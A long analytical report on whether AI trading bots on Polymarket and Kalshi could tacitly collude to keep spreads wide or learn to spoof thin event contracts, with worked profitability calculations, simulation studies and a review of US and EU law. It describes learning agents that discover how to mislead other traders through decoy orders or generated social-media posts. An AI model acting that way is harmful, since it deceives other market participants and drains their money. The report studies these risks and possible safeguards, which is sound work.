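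Fees may also widen spreads. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, analysed the trades on Polymarket's first exchange system, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. They estimate from trade prices that the median effective spread fell from 1.5 cents in 2022 to 0.7 cents in 2025. It rose to 0.8 cents in early 2026, as Polymarket began charging traders who accept resting orders. By comparing markets before and after the change, they estimate that the fee added 0.8 cents to the spread. That seems large next to the small rise in the median, and they present it only as approximate.

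### Who supplies the quotes

Dubach measured how concentrated supply is by looking at the wallets (Polymarket accounts) whose resting orders other traders accepted. The median market had about 32 "effective makers", the number of equally active wallets that would produce the same concentration. One market in ten had about eight or fewer, and one to three wallets dominated the most concentrated markets.

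Supply looks much more concentrated across the whole exchange, where Qin and Yang found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 84.1% of the volume from resting orders. The two findings are compatible because 1% is still more than 12,000 wallets, and a market can have dozens of suppliers even if most are professionals who also supply many other markets.

The number of wallets can overstate the number of competitors because one person may use several, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. Dubach's measure also covers four weeks of completed trades, so it doesn't show how many makers were quoting at the same time. Two bots could be the only makers quoting a thin contract for an afternoon, even if 20 wallets traded it that month.

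### How much of the trading is automated?

There seems to be no official figure. Widely repeated estimates, such as 30%, come from vendors and don't separate language models from simple scripts.

The best available estimates infer automation from how often an account trades. Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, labels a Polymarket wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or makes at least 1,000 trades overall. In Bloomberg's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino applied this rule to every wallet active since the start of 2025. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other wallets. According to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*, these high-volume accounts made up 5% of wallets and 75% of trading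 volume.

The 1,000-trade rule is a crude way to tell bots from people. A keen sports bettor could reach 1,000 trades in the 16 months Bloomberg studied by making about two a day, and a language-model bot that traded a few times a week would count as a person.

The pattern on Kalshi is similar. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied its election markets in the month before the 2024 US election. Traders with more than 5,000 trades (over 150 a day) accounted for 79% of the volume. Trading that often by hand is hard, but Crane and Strumpf didn't identify bots.

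Accounts that look automated also seem to do much of the quoting. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper in which Della Vedova found that bots picked the right outcome only 49.9% of the time but still made $133 million by trading earlier and at better prices, much as market makers do. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that successful Polymarket traders tend to post limit orders, while unsuccessful ones accept other people's.

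### How patient would the bots have to be?

Ren and colleagues note that few studies have observed language-model agents trading together in a live market. None seems to have tested for collusion among bots in a live event market, so the argument here is inferred from theory, simulations and the market data. A researcher could test for such collusion by posting narrower quotes on randomly chosen contracts and checking whether rivals respond more strongly than short-term profit would justify.

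Suppose that traders want 1,000 shares per period and *n* bots supply them. If every bot quotes prices that leave it a margin of 3 cents a share, they split $30. A bot that cuts its margin to 2 cents takes all the trade and earns $20 that period. The others then compete from the next period on, which leaves a margin of 1 cent, so the bots split $10. In the earlier notation, W = 30/n, U = 20 and C = 10/n, and holding back pays if

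δ ≥ (20 − 30/n)/(20 − 10/n) = (2n − 3)/(2n − 1).

| Bots | Each earns by holding back | One-time gain from undercutting | Loss in each later period | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | $6.00 | $14.00 | $4.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $17.00 | $2.00 | 0.89 |
| 32 | $0.94 | $19.06 | $0.63 | 0.97 |

With each additional bot, undercutting becomes more tempting and the undercutter has less to lose afterwards. The last row corresponds to Dubach's median market. Tacit collusion is more plausible in contracts where only two or three wallets supply the quotes.

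### One long contract or many short ones

The δ in this condition is the bot's discount factor multiplied by the chance that the market is still open next period. The discount factor hardly matters over short periods, because a bot that discounts money by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997.

Suppose a contract on whether a minister will resign this year has a 5% chance each day of being settled by news. With one period per day, δ is 0.9997 × 0.95, or about 0.95, which is high enough for up to 20 bots to keep spreads wide. Long contracts are fairly common outside sports. Asterisk (2026) analysed Kalshi and Polymarket contracts after removing categories with little informational value, and about a quarter of the rest lasted at least 90 days.

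If each bot can change its quotes once a minute on a single five-minute contract, a bot that ignores the clock would find the market still open the next minute four times out of five, so δ is about 0.8. That is enough for five bots, but six would need 0.82.

A known end time should rule out tacit collusion on a single contract. Bots can't be punished after the last minute, so they should undercut each other then. If every bot expects this, none has future profits to protect in the minute before, so they should undercut then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first minute. But language models may not reason this way. Galanis found no sign that traders considered how many turns they had left.

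Many short contracts come in series, which largely removes this obstacle. In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. If a new one opens as each one ends, there are 288 a day. A bot that undercuts its rivals in one contract will probably meet them again in the next. If the chance of meeting again is 99.9% and each contract counts as one period, δ is about 0.999 and the condition holds for up to 1,000 bots.

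So many bots would be very unlikely to settle on the same wide spread. The figure only means that impatience wouldn't stop them.

The best-known series are also too heavily traded to count as thin. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket's five-minute, fifteen-minute and four-hour cryptocurrency contracts together traded $30–40 million a day by March 2026. Most of that was on Bitcoin, with very little on coins such as Dogecoin. A series on a smaller coin or a city's daily temperature would be a better candidate.

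The same bots can also compete on several contracts at once, since Polymarket had about 11,000 active markets on the day of the September count. In principle, a bot that undercut its rival on the rain contract could face a price war on the temperature contract too. The bots would have to connect a rival's behaviour across markets, which the pricing experiments did not test.

### What rivals can see

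On an order book, traders can see a narrower quote before anyone has traded on it. Polymarket's public data feed shows the price, the side and the new quantity whenever the book changes. In Dubach's archive, the typical update arrived about 42 milliseconds after the change. A language model takes far longer than that to decide how to respond, but on a thin contract it may still respond before the next customer arrives.

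Slow trading could help the bots keep spreads wide by giving rivals time to match a lower margin before anyone trades. If one of two bots cuts its margin to 2 cents and the other matches in time, they split $20, so the first earns $10 instead of $15. Undercutting therefore lowers its expected immediate profit if the rival matches in time more than half the time. With five bots, the other four would have to match in time at least seven times out of eight.

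Irregular trading makes wide spreads harder to sustain. An unusually large order raises a bot's gain from undercutting but not its later losses. With five bots and δ = 0.9, undercutting is profitable whenever a bot expects an order more than about 2.6 times the normal size. Demand on an event contract often jumps when news breaks, and bots can anticipate the timing when the news is scheduled, as with an inflation report.

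Identifying who has undercut is harder. Polymarket's data feed doesn't show who placed an order, but its record of completed trades shows both wallets, so after the first sale at the lower price, rivals can find out which wallet was responsible. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) describes how traders already use these records to copy successful wallets. Kalshi doesn't make this kind of data available, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

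A bot can start a price war without knowing who its rival is. But on Polymarket, a wallet's record could help the bot recognise a regular rival and tell a newcomer from an old rival that has started to undercut. This makes tacit collusion somewhat easier on Polymarket than on Kalshi, although a trader can avoid a bad reputation by opening another wallet.

### Noise

Unlike traders in a Kyle market, bots on an order book can see a rival's quote change, but they still have to guess why it changed. Suppose two bots each bid 47 cents for the rain contract and offer to sell at 53. One lowers its selling price to 52. It might be undercutting the other, responding to a drier forecast, or trying to sell shares it already holds. If it also lowers its bid to 46, a new forecast is the more likely reason.

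Noise of this kind makes enforcement harder. A bot that treats every such change as undercutting will start price wars by mistake, and one that ignores the changes can lose customers to a rival that really is undercutting.

Noise can also keep spreads wide without enforcement, because it can cause learning market makers to rank a narrower quote below a wider one by mistake. On a thin contract, they have few trades from which to discover the mistake. If learning bots did keep spreads wide on such a contract, such errors would be at least as likely an explanation as a threat of retaliation.

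### Newcomers

Holding back works only if everyone who might quote does it. A newcomer has no share of the $30 to lose, and it gets all the trade if it quotes a 2-cent margin. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a seller that entered and left the market at random weakened collusion considerably.

Entry is easy in event markets because ordinary traders can post limit orders. Exchanges are also trying to attract professionals. In August 2026 Kalshi launched a real-time order-book feed for market makers and other trading firms and gave up its share of the data revenue for a year (Chepkova, 2026, *Kalshi Launches Real-Time Level 2 Data Feed for Institutional Traders*).

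Many thin contracts, though, offer market makers little profit to compete for. Asterisk found that the median trading volume of contracts that help people interpret the news, on topics such as recessions and inflation, had fallen to $13,000 by the end of 2025. At 50 cents a share, that is 26,000 shares. Even if market makers handled all of that trading, a margin of 3 cents a share would earn them a total of $780 over the life of the contract.

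Few firms would assign a person to watch a thin contract, so its spread may stay wide because no other traders are competing to narrow it. A language-model bot that can watch thousands of small contracts cheaply might enter and narrow the spread. But if only two or three such bots entered, they could also keep it wide by not competing on price.

### Rewards for narrow quotes

Exchanges pay traders to keep spreads narrow. Polymarket pays more for orders close to the midpoint and for quotes on both sides, and pays nothing for orders beyond a maximum spread set for each market (*Liquidity Rewards*). Kalshi takes a snapshot of the order book every second and pays for resting orders that improve liquidity, even if nobody accepts them (*Liquidity Incentive Program*). Gemini's scoring formula divides by the spread raised to a power (*Liquidity Rewards Program*). If that power were 2, halving the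 spread would quadruple a trader's score.

These rewards can make tacit collusion much harder. Suppose the exchange adds $10 per period, shared among the bots with a margin of 2 cents or less. Two bots that hold back at 3 cents still earn $15 each. One that undercuts now earns $20 + $10 = $30, and each earns $5 + $5 = $10 once they compete. The required δ is

(30 − 15)/(30 − 10) = 0.75,

up from 0.33. With five bots it rises from 0.78 to 0.92. However, if the exchange also paid for 3-cent quotes, and paid every bot the same amount, the reward would cancel out and the required δ would not change. The cutoff matters more than the size of the budget.

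In August 2026 Polymarket added $1 million in rewards for short cryptocurrency contracts, including $550,000 for five-minute ones. Bots meet most often on the five-minute contracts, so the threat of a future price war should be most effective there.

Some other payments may favour established market makers. Polymarket returns part of its fees to traders whose resting orders get filled. From November 20, 2026, the share was due to depend on volume tiers instead of daily pools, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*. If high-volume traders get a larger share, a small newcomer will find it harder to match their prices.

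Kalshi also pays designated liquidity providers for meeting set requirements on some contracts. Traders that have signed a market-maker agreement bid for this role by stating the lowest payment they would accept, according to Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*. The bidding is competitive, but a few firms may then do most of the quoting.

### Is there enough time to learn?

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists long training as one of the practical barriers to collusion by Q-learners. The barrier is especially high on a thin contract. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed at least about 400,000 periods of training. In Dubach's random sample, the number of trades in four weeks ranged from 100 to 24,378. If a Q-learner needed one trade for each update, that much training would take about 15 months on the busiest of these contracts and 300 years on the quietest,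 so almost any contract would resolve before the training finished.

A series of contracts gives the bot more time to learn if it carries its Q-table from one contract to the next. At one update a minute, a bot trading a series of five-minute contracts would reach 400,000 updates in about nine months. But on a thin series, many minutes would pass without a trade, and the bot's rivals would probably have changed their software by then.

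Firms could also train their bots in a simulation before deploying them, but Calvano and colleagues' pre-trained sellers mostly stopped colluding when they first faced sellers they hadn't trained with.

Prompted language models avoid most of this delay. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers set high prices within 300 rounds, which would take five hours at one decision a minute. But Agrawal and colleagues found little sign of tacit collusion in their double auction, which is closer to an exchange than Fish and colleagues' pricing game.

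### Copies of one model

Bots that run the same model could avoid the problem of strangers, because each would face copies of itself. Many people could end up running the same model without planning to, simply by using the same product. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, quotes the co-founder of the software company Valory describing Polystrat, an AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. Polystrat may not act as a market maker, but a similar product that did could put dozens of copies on the same contract.

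Of all the conditions, this one probably makes the largest difference to whether bots could start keeping spreads wide. It is less certain whether they could continue. Tran and Yu's trained copies often settled on the same high price, but only some pairs enforced it.

Copies that keep spreads wide but don't punish undercutting depend on every other trader keeping spreads wide too. A short script that always quotes one cent inside the best price would take their customers. Copies that retaliate could make the script unprofitable, but only by giving up their own margin for as long as it keeps quoting. If the script doesn't respond to losses, they would have to choose between a permanent price war and losing trades to it.

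## Would a bot learn to spoof a thin event contract?

Spoofing pays better on a thin order book, because a modest number of false bids can change how the book looks. But news can make an event contract nearly worthless within seconds, and a trader with large false bids on the book may end up owning all those shares. The stock-market simulations mostly leave out this risk. Spoofing also works only on traders who watch the order book. The language-model bots documented so far rely mainly on the best prices and the news, so a misleading post may fool them more easily than a false bid.

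### How depth changes the profit

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulated market of Wang and colleagues. It had 12 traders who ignored the order book, 12 who read it, a market maker and a spoofer. The market maker posted small buy and sell orders at evenly spaced prices. The researchers varied the distance between its best bid and best offer (16, 64 or 256 price steps) and the spacing between orders on each side (10, 50 or 100 steps), which gave nine markets from very liquid to very thin.

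Each time the spoofer acted, it placed a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid and offered one real unit for sale. Gu and colleagues tried three ways of pricing that unit. The first spoofer always asked one step more than the asset's estimated value. The second used the fixed markup that had earned the most in trial runs. The third used reinforcement learning to choose a markup of 1 to 200 steps based on the best prices, the volume imbalance and recent price movements.

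All three spoofers made money in all nine markets, but much less in the liquid ones. The best fixed markup was 10 steps in the most liquid market and 140 in the thinnest, where the spoofer sold less often but earned far more per sale. The book readers lost most in thin markets, except against the first spoofer, whose cheap offers often left them better off. Traders who ignored the book gained, because the misled buyers paid them higher prices.

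The market maker weakened the decoys in two ways. Its offers near the asset's true value gave traders who read the order book evidence that a modest bid could succeed. Those offers were also often cheaper than the spoofer's own, so buyers took them first.

This experiment shows how much spoofing can earn, but it doesn't test whether an agent would discover it. Gu and colleagues built the decoy into every version, so the learner chose only a selling price. They also note that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about liquidity, because a spoofer can complete its trades faster in a busy market.

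That objection may matter for the thinnest event contracts. The simulated traders that read the order book needed at least four past trades to learn from, and ignored the book if one side was empty. The quietest contract in Dubach's random sample had about one trade every seven hours, so a spoofer there could wait a long time for a trader to mislead.

### Cancelling, spread and depth

A spoofer needs to cancel orders before they fill, and event exchanges make cancelling easy. Some pay for resting orders that nobody accepts, so a spoofer might earn a reward for a decoy placed close enough to the midpoint. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (Chen, Long and Su, 2026) reports that on some Polymarket contracts, including sports, an order that would trade immediately is first held for a few seconds. If the owner of a resting bid can cancel during that delay, a spoofer has extra time to withdraw the decoy.

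The spread on a thin event contract also favours spoofing. García Arenas proved that a spread close to zero removes the reason to manipulate, but these contracts often have spreads of several cents.

The decoy takes less money in a thin order book. In the rain contract's book, bidding for another 200 shares at the best bid of 38 cents would raise the volume imbalance from 0.33 to 0.6 and tie up $76. If the book were 100 times as deep, the same change would take 20,000 shares and $7,600.

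A decoy at 38 cents risks being filled, though, because only the 200 shares already waiting at that price are ahead of it. At 37 cents it would be safer, but it would leave the volume imbalance unchanged and could mislead only traders who look deeper into the order book.

### What if someone fills the decoy?

Suppose a bot owns 100 shares of the rain contract and would gain 2 cents a share, or $2 in total, by selling now. It has a 20% chance of finding a buyer in the next few seconds, and tilting the order book with a decoy order would raise that to 50%. The decoy is therefore worth 0.30 × $2 = 60 cents on average.

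Now suppose that tilting the book takes 1,000 decoy shares, and that the bot would lose 9 cents on each if someone filled them just after a drier forecast came out. That is a loss of $90. Spoofing pays only if the chance of such a fill, p, satisfies

90p < 0.60, or p < 0.67%.

If 200 shares are enough in a thinner book, the possible loss is $18 and the limit rises to 3.3%.

The loss could be much larger than 9 cents a share. If the new forecast rules out rain, shares bought at 38 cents are worth nothing, and the two limits fall to 0.16% and 0.79%. A loss like this could not happen in Gu and colleagues' simulation, because the asset's value typically stayed within about 0.3% of its average.

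The protection this gives depends on the contract. If a decoy stands for ten seconds, a 0.67% chance of a fill corresponds to damaging news about once every 25 minutes. Prices can jump more often than that during a live game. News had a 5% chance each day of settling the contract on a minister's resignation, which is less than one in 100,000 for any ten seconds, so fill risk would hardly deter a spoofer there. A bot can also avoid scheduled news, such as an inflation report, by cancelling its decoy beforehand.

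The example leaves out several factors that could make spoofing less profitable. A bot that fails to sell now may still sell later, so an immediate sale is worth less than the full $2. Exchanges may also charge a fee. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives its trading bot a Kalshi fee schedule under which a resting order filled at 42 cents costs about 0.43 cents a share. Subtracting that fee from the 2-cent gain lowers the first limit from 0.67% to 0.52%. The example also ignores legal penalties and the possibility that other traders will stop trusting the order book.

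Other omissions make spoofing look less profitable than it is. The decoy might raise the selling price as well as the chance of a sale, as it did in Gu and colleagues' study. The bot can also profit when its bids are filled, for example if an impatient seller with no news sells to it at 38 cents when the shares are worth 40.

Rare, large losses are also hard to learn from, so a Q-learner could keep spoofing at a loss or give up when spoofing is profitable. Suppose the chance of a harmful fill is 1%, and spoofing with 1,000 shares therefore loses 30 cents per attempt on average. A bot that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never having such a fill, and would then estimate that spoofing is profitable. If the chance is 0.5%, spoofing gains 15 cents per attempt on average. But with a learning rate of 0.1, one bad fill lowers the Q-table entry by about $9, and the bot may not try again. The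 same learning bias made Dou and colleagues' traders avoid large orders.

### Orders that could not be filled

Until May 2026, traders on Polymarket could avoid fill risk by deliberately making their side of a trade fail after it was matched. They had time to do this because Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and settles the trades on a blockchain a little later. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found about 2.04 million failed settlements between August 2025 and August 2026 and attributed 49% of them to deliberate cancellation. If those orders had settled, their owners would have lost a net $103.7 million.

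Chen and colleagues point out that such an order could already have affected the displayed price even though nobody could complete a trade with it. A spoofer who could void every harmful fill would lose almost nothing, so spoofing in the example above would be profitable no matter how likely a fill was.

Shen and colleagues also describe decoys aimed at arbitrage bots, which look for related contracts whose prices are inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three skaters will win a race, and Yes shares on them cost 30, 30 and 35 cents. A bot that buys all three pays 95 cents and is guaranteed to get a dollar back. If one of the purchases fails, it is left with a bet instead of a guaranteed profit.

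In a women's speed-skating market, a trader used ten wallets to post false opportunities of this kind, then voided the orders after a bot had begun to build a position. The bot had to sell its leftover shares at a loss, into a low bid that was already waiting. The wallet that placed that bid later collected $4,415. People designed this scheme, so it is evidence that bots in event markets can fall for decoys, but not that a bot would learn to place them.

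On May 4, 2026, Polymarket began moving traders to wallets that don't let them withdraw the money behind an order before settlement. The share of failed settlements fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days and averaged 0.04% after that. Chen and colleagues found similar weaknesses in three other blockchain-based event markets.

Researchers can count failed settlements because they leave a public record, but an ordinary decoy, cancelled before anyone accepts it, leaves no trace on the blockchain. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) explains that Polymarket's public trading records don't include resting quotes. A researcher can watch a large bid appear and vanish in the exchange's anonymous live feed, but can't check whether the same trader was selling at the time.

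### Do language-model bots read the order book?

Some language-model bots see little of the order book. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models trade with real money on Kalshi, and later also on Polymarket, between January and March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, spreads, settlement rules, its own holdings and its recent results, and it could also search the web. A decoy buy order below the best bid would not have directly changed any of this information. The models couldn't have spoofed anyone either, because their orders traded immediately instead of resting on the book.

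Timing is another obstacle. If a bot checks the market every 30 minutes, it has only a 0.6% chance of seeing a decoy that stands for ten seconds. A spoofer could leave the decoy up for longer, but that gives other traders more time to fill it.

Arora and Malpani's bot had more access. It ran on GPT-4.1 nano, an older and very small model, and acted every five minutes in recorded Kalshi markets. It saw the best bid and offer and could request the full order book. It could also place and cancel resting orders, so it had every tool a spoofer needs. However, the benchmark replays past orders, which can't react to the bot. Spoofing can't work in such a test, so training a bot on it wouldn't reward spoofing.

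The bot's instructions were to compare prices with its own probability estimates and to consider placing orders inside the spread. A decoy could mislead a bot like this indirectly. If faster programs that read the order book respond to the decoy by raising the best bid, the language-model bot may raise its own bid or treat the higher price as a sign that other traders know something. A bot that trades on news alone would be hard to spoof with orders.

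### Misleading trades

An LMSR market has no resting orders to fake, but a trader can still mislead others by buying or selling shares. In the earlier example with b = 100, a trader paid $23.07 for 50 Yes shares. Selling them back immediately would only return the $23.07. But if others take the purchase as a sign of inside knowledge and buy another 50 Yes shares, the first trader can sell the original 50 for $29.24, a profit of $6.17.

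This could also happen on an order book. In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi discusses a Polymarket account opened on January 14, 2026, and used to buy over $40,000 of shares in a bet that the United States would strike Iran that day. The shares cost an average of 15.6 cents each, and the price rose as high as 55 cents during the buying. No strike came, and the shares expired worthless.

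Sethi thinks the trader had quite likely heard of a real plan that was then postponed. But the same person could have used a second wallet to bet against a strike at the higher prices. At an average of 40 cents, about 100,000 shares would have made up for the loss. Sethi calls this spoofing, even though the misleading orders are executed, and says nobody knows how common it is on Polymarket. Bots that automatically copy suspected insiders would be natural victims.

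*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reviews research finding that earlier attempts to manipulate event markets moved prices only briefly. In laboratory markets, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. This is reassuring for people who use the prices as forecasts, but a spoofer needs the price to stay wrong only until it has sold.

### Misleading posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement learner control of a language model's social media posts. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund. About every 30 seconds, the learner chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 that set the tone of a post. The program turned that number into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted a small Llama model to write a post about the stock in that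 tone.

A second trader sampled recent posts about once a minute, used another model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of that sentiment. The learner was not told what either number did, and its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

The learner's profit averaged $533 per session when it could not post and $803 when it could, about 50% more. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learner had found out how to influence the other trader for its own benefit.

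The evidence for this is weaker than the 50% makes it seem. The second trader's average loss grew by 14%, from about $17 to $20, which accounts for roughly 1% of the learner's extra profit. The rest came from the replayed orders, perhaps because the misled trader moved the price, or from chance. Profits varied so much that the $270 increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, if the sessions were independent. Byrd also tested the learner on the same hour of data it had trained on, and the second trader never learned to distrust the posts.

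Still, this kind of manipulation suits language-model bots better than decoy orders do. Many of them search the web before trading, and Ross and colleagues found that false comments in a prompt made several models trade in the wrong direction. A post also stays online for hours with none of a decoy order's risk of being filled.

People already manipulate event contracts through public statements. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*, the former congressman George Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026 while making public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading. Kalshi found that the statements moved the price as he intended and that he made $17,839.57. It banned him permanently and fined him $71,356. The CFTC has also pursued him, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos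 for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union*.

### Has anyone been caught spoofing an event contract?

There seems to be no public enforcement case about spoofing in an event contract. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the federal ban on spoofing applies to event contracts on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi. But according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, no regulated exchange had disciplined a trader for any alleged manipulation of an event contract until February 25, 2026. Kalshi announced two cases that day, both about inside information.

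The lack of cases is only weak evidence that spoofing is rare, because enforcement can take years. In May 2026 the CFTC fined a trader $200,000 for alleged spoofing on about 50 occasions, mostly in Treasury bond futures (Orrick, *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market*, 2026). The orders dated from 2019. If cases about event contracts took as long, decoy orders placed during the trading boom of 2026 might not lead to a fine until 2032 or later.

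## What can law, exchanges and developers do when nobody agreed or intended harm?

US law bans spoofing only when somebody intended to cancel the order, and collusion usually breaks competition law only when there was an agreement. A bot that learned on its own to mislead other traders or keep its spread wide may break neither rule. Exchanges can change how orders and prices work without having to prove intent, but most such changes also make honest quoting more expensive, especially on thin contracts. Developers can train bots differently and test them before release, though researchers have tried this only in simulations.

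### How much intent does US law require?

The 2010 law that banned spoofing also banned two other practices on futures and swaps exchanges. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC applies a different standard to each:

| Banned practice | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading during the period that determines a settlement price | Recklessness is enough |
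| Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |

Recklessness here means conduct so careless that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of it.

A developer who writes a program to place 1,000 false bids and withdraw them ten seconds later plainly intends to cancel them. The CFTC refused requests to require an intent to manipulate, so it doesn't matter whether the developer meant to deceive anyone. But the developer of a learning agent like Byrd's trains it only to make a profit, and may not know that it places bids it never benefits from filling. Byrd thinks that under the CFTC's guidance, the ban may not cover such inadvertent spoofing.

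The CFTC has pursued people for spoofing despite having to prove intent. Byrd notes that it filed and resolved 16 such cases in 2020, one with a record $920 million settlement.

The weaker standard for settlement periods could in principle cover decoys, since the CFTC says even unfilled bids can disrupt trading by sending false signals. But it would rarely help with event contracts, because their payout usually depends on an event rather than a price that traders set.

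The CFTC's broader 2011 rules against manipulation and deception are more promising. They cover reckless conduct, so they might apply to a developer who had strong evidence that a bot was spoofing and left it running. *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, by Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, describes the agency's new powers as vast.

A bot that misleads others through real purchases is a harder case. Fox and Glosten (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, report that federal appeals courts are sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

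### Whose intent, and which effects?

One way to close the gap is to look for intent in whoever deploys the bot. A firm that sees its bot place and cancel large bids before every sale, and releases it anyway, has chosen that behaviour. But this approach rewards firms for not checking what their bots do. It also works poorly when one company trains the language model, another builds the bot and a customer runs it, because each may see only part of the pattern.

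If developers were liable for foreseeable harm, they would no longer benefit from not knowing what their agents might do. Several published simulations have shown profit-seeking learning agents misleading other traders, so a developer could hardly call such harm unforeseeable. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require detectors of disruptive behaviour as a good-faith effort. A firm that had installed and tested them would then have a defence.

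This would be a negligence standard, and the CFTC reads the spoofing ban as excluding negligence. But Congress may not need to amend the ban, because it also gave the CFTC power to prohibit other practices that disrupt fair and equitable trading.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation goes further than this, covering orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, even if the trader did not intend it. A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it and compliance with an accepted market practice. The regulation applies to instruments traded on European venues, so it would not govern a bot on Kalshi.

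Orders are hard to judge by their effects because honest cancellations can mislead people too, such as when a market maker cancels after a new weather forecast. An investigator would have to check what happened before the bot cancelled. If it usually cancels after news, it has a plausible reason, but if it usually cancels just after selling its own shares, it doesn't.

### When there is no agreement to find

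Tacit collusion is harder to address by law because each bot may do nothing illegal. Han (2022) explains in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* that competition authorities usually look for communication, partly because it is hard to tell how far a price exceeds costs. Han also quotes an OECD background paper that found "no legal basis to attribute liability to a computer engineer" whose machine had taught itself to coordinate prices with other machines.

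An older case shows what evidence such authorities had. In the early 1990s, US stock prices usually moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar. Christie and Schultz found in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded securities, as *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) recounts. Dealers who quote only in even eighths can't have a spread below 25 cents. According to Han, dealers who broke the pattern also faced open harassment. Bots that keep spreads wide by watching each other's quotes would leave no evidence of that kind.

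Lawmakers could ban outcomes such as wide spreads even when nobody agreed to them, but spreads are often wide for legitimate reasons. In the earlier example where one trader in five knew the answer, competing dealers needed a 20-cent spread to break even.

They could instead ban responses that make undercutting unprofitable. That would cover the enforcement that defines tacit collusion, but it could also prohibit ordinary competition, such as a bot just matching its rival's price.

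The law is easier to apply when competitors share a supplier. If several firms knowingly chose the same vendor's quoting bot because it keeps spreads wide, a court might infer an agreement from those choices. It would have less reason to do so if the firms had picked a popular product without knowing how it behaves.

### Where event-contract rules stand

The Dechert guide lists the misconduct that the CFTC says it polices in event contracts: insider trading, wash sales (trades with oneself), pre-arranged trades, disruptive trading, fraud and manipulation. Two market makers that both keep their spreads wide are not obviously doing any of these. They trade with customers, not each other, so they have not pre-arranged a trade.

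Regulated exchanges must monitor all trading in real time for disorder and anomalies, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*. Exchanges can catch spoofing more easily than outside researchers can, because they can check whether the account that withdrew a large bid was also selling.

Proving intent from those records is harder. One of Kalshi's first two disciplinary cases began with social media videos that appeared to show a candidate trading on his own candidacy. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), Kalshi contacted him the same day and he acknowledged knowing the trades were improper. A learning bot is unlikely to provide that kind of evidence.

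The CFTC's main proposals of 2026 address other questions. In June it proposed rules on which event contracts are in the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026). In October it proposed writing into its rules its view that it, not the states, has exclusive jurisdiction over these markets (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

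On December 3 the CFTC proposed rules on exchanges' marketing and incentive programmes and allowed 60 days for comments (CoinLab, *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule*, 2026). An advisory committee put both AI and prediction markets on the agenda of its first meeting in August (Gibson Dunn, *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (August 14, 2026)*, 2026).

Exchanges can change how they run their markets without waiting for new law. But no exchange seems to have tested the following measures against learning bots. The evidence comes from simulations and from stock and currency markets.

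### Smaller price steps

Cartea, Chang and Penalva studied the effect of tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change, in *Algorithms and supracompetitive prices in electronic markets*. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) summarises this line of work as finding that market-making algorithms learned to collude tacitly, and that whether they did so depended strictly on the tick size and the coarseness of the available prices.

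The earlier example of two bots that share 1,000 shares of trade per period, and earn $15 each at a margin of 3 cents, shows why the tick might matter. With a 1-cent tick, undercutting earned $20 once. With a tick of a tenth of a cent, a bot needs to cut its margin only to 2.9 cents and earns $29. If competition then drives the margin down to one tick, each bot earns 50 cents per period. The discount factor required for holding back rises from 0.33 to

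(29 − 15)/(29 − 0.5) = 0.49.

With five bots it rises only from 0.78 to 0.80, so a smaller tick does little to discourage collusion among larger groups. Customers would still benefit if the bots competed, because the margin could fall to a tenth of a cent instead of a full cent.

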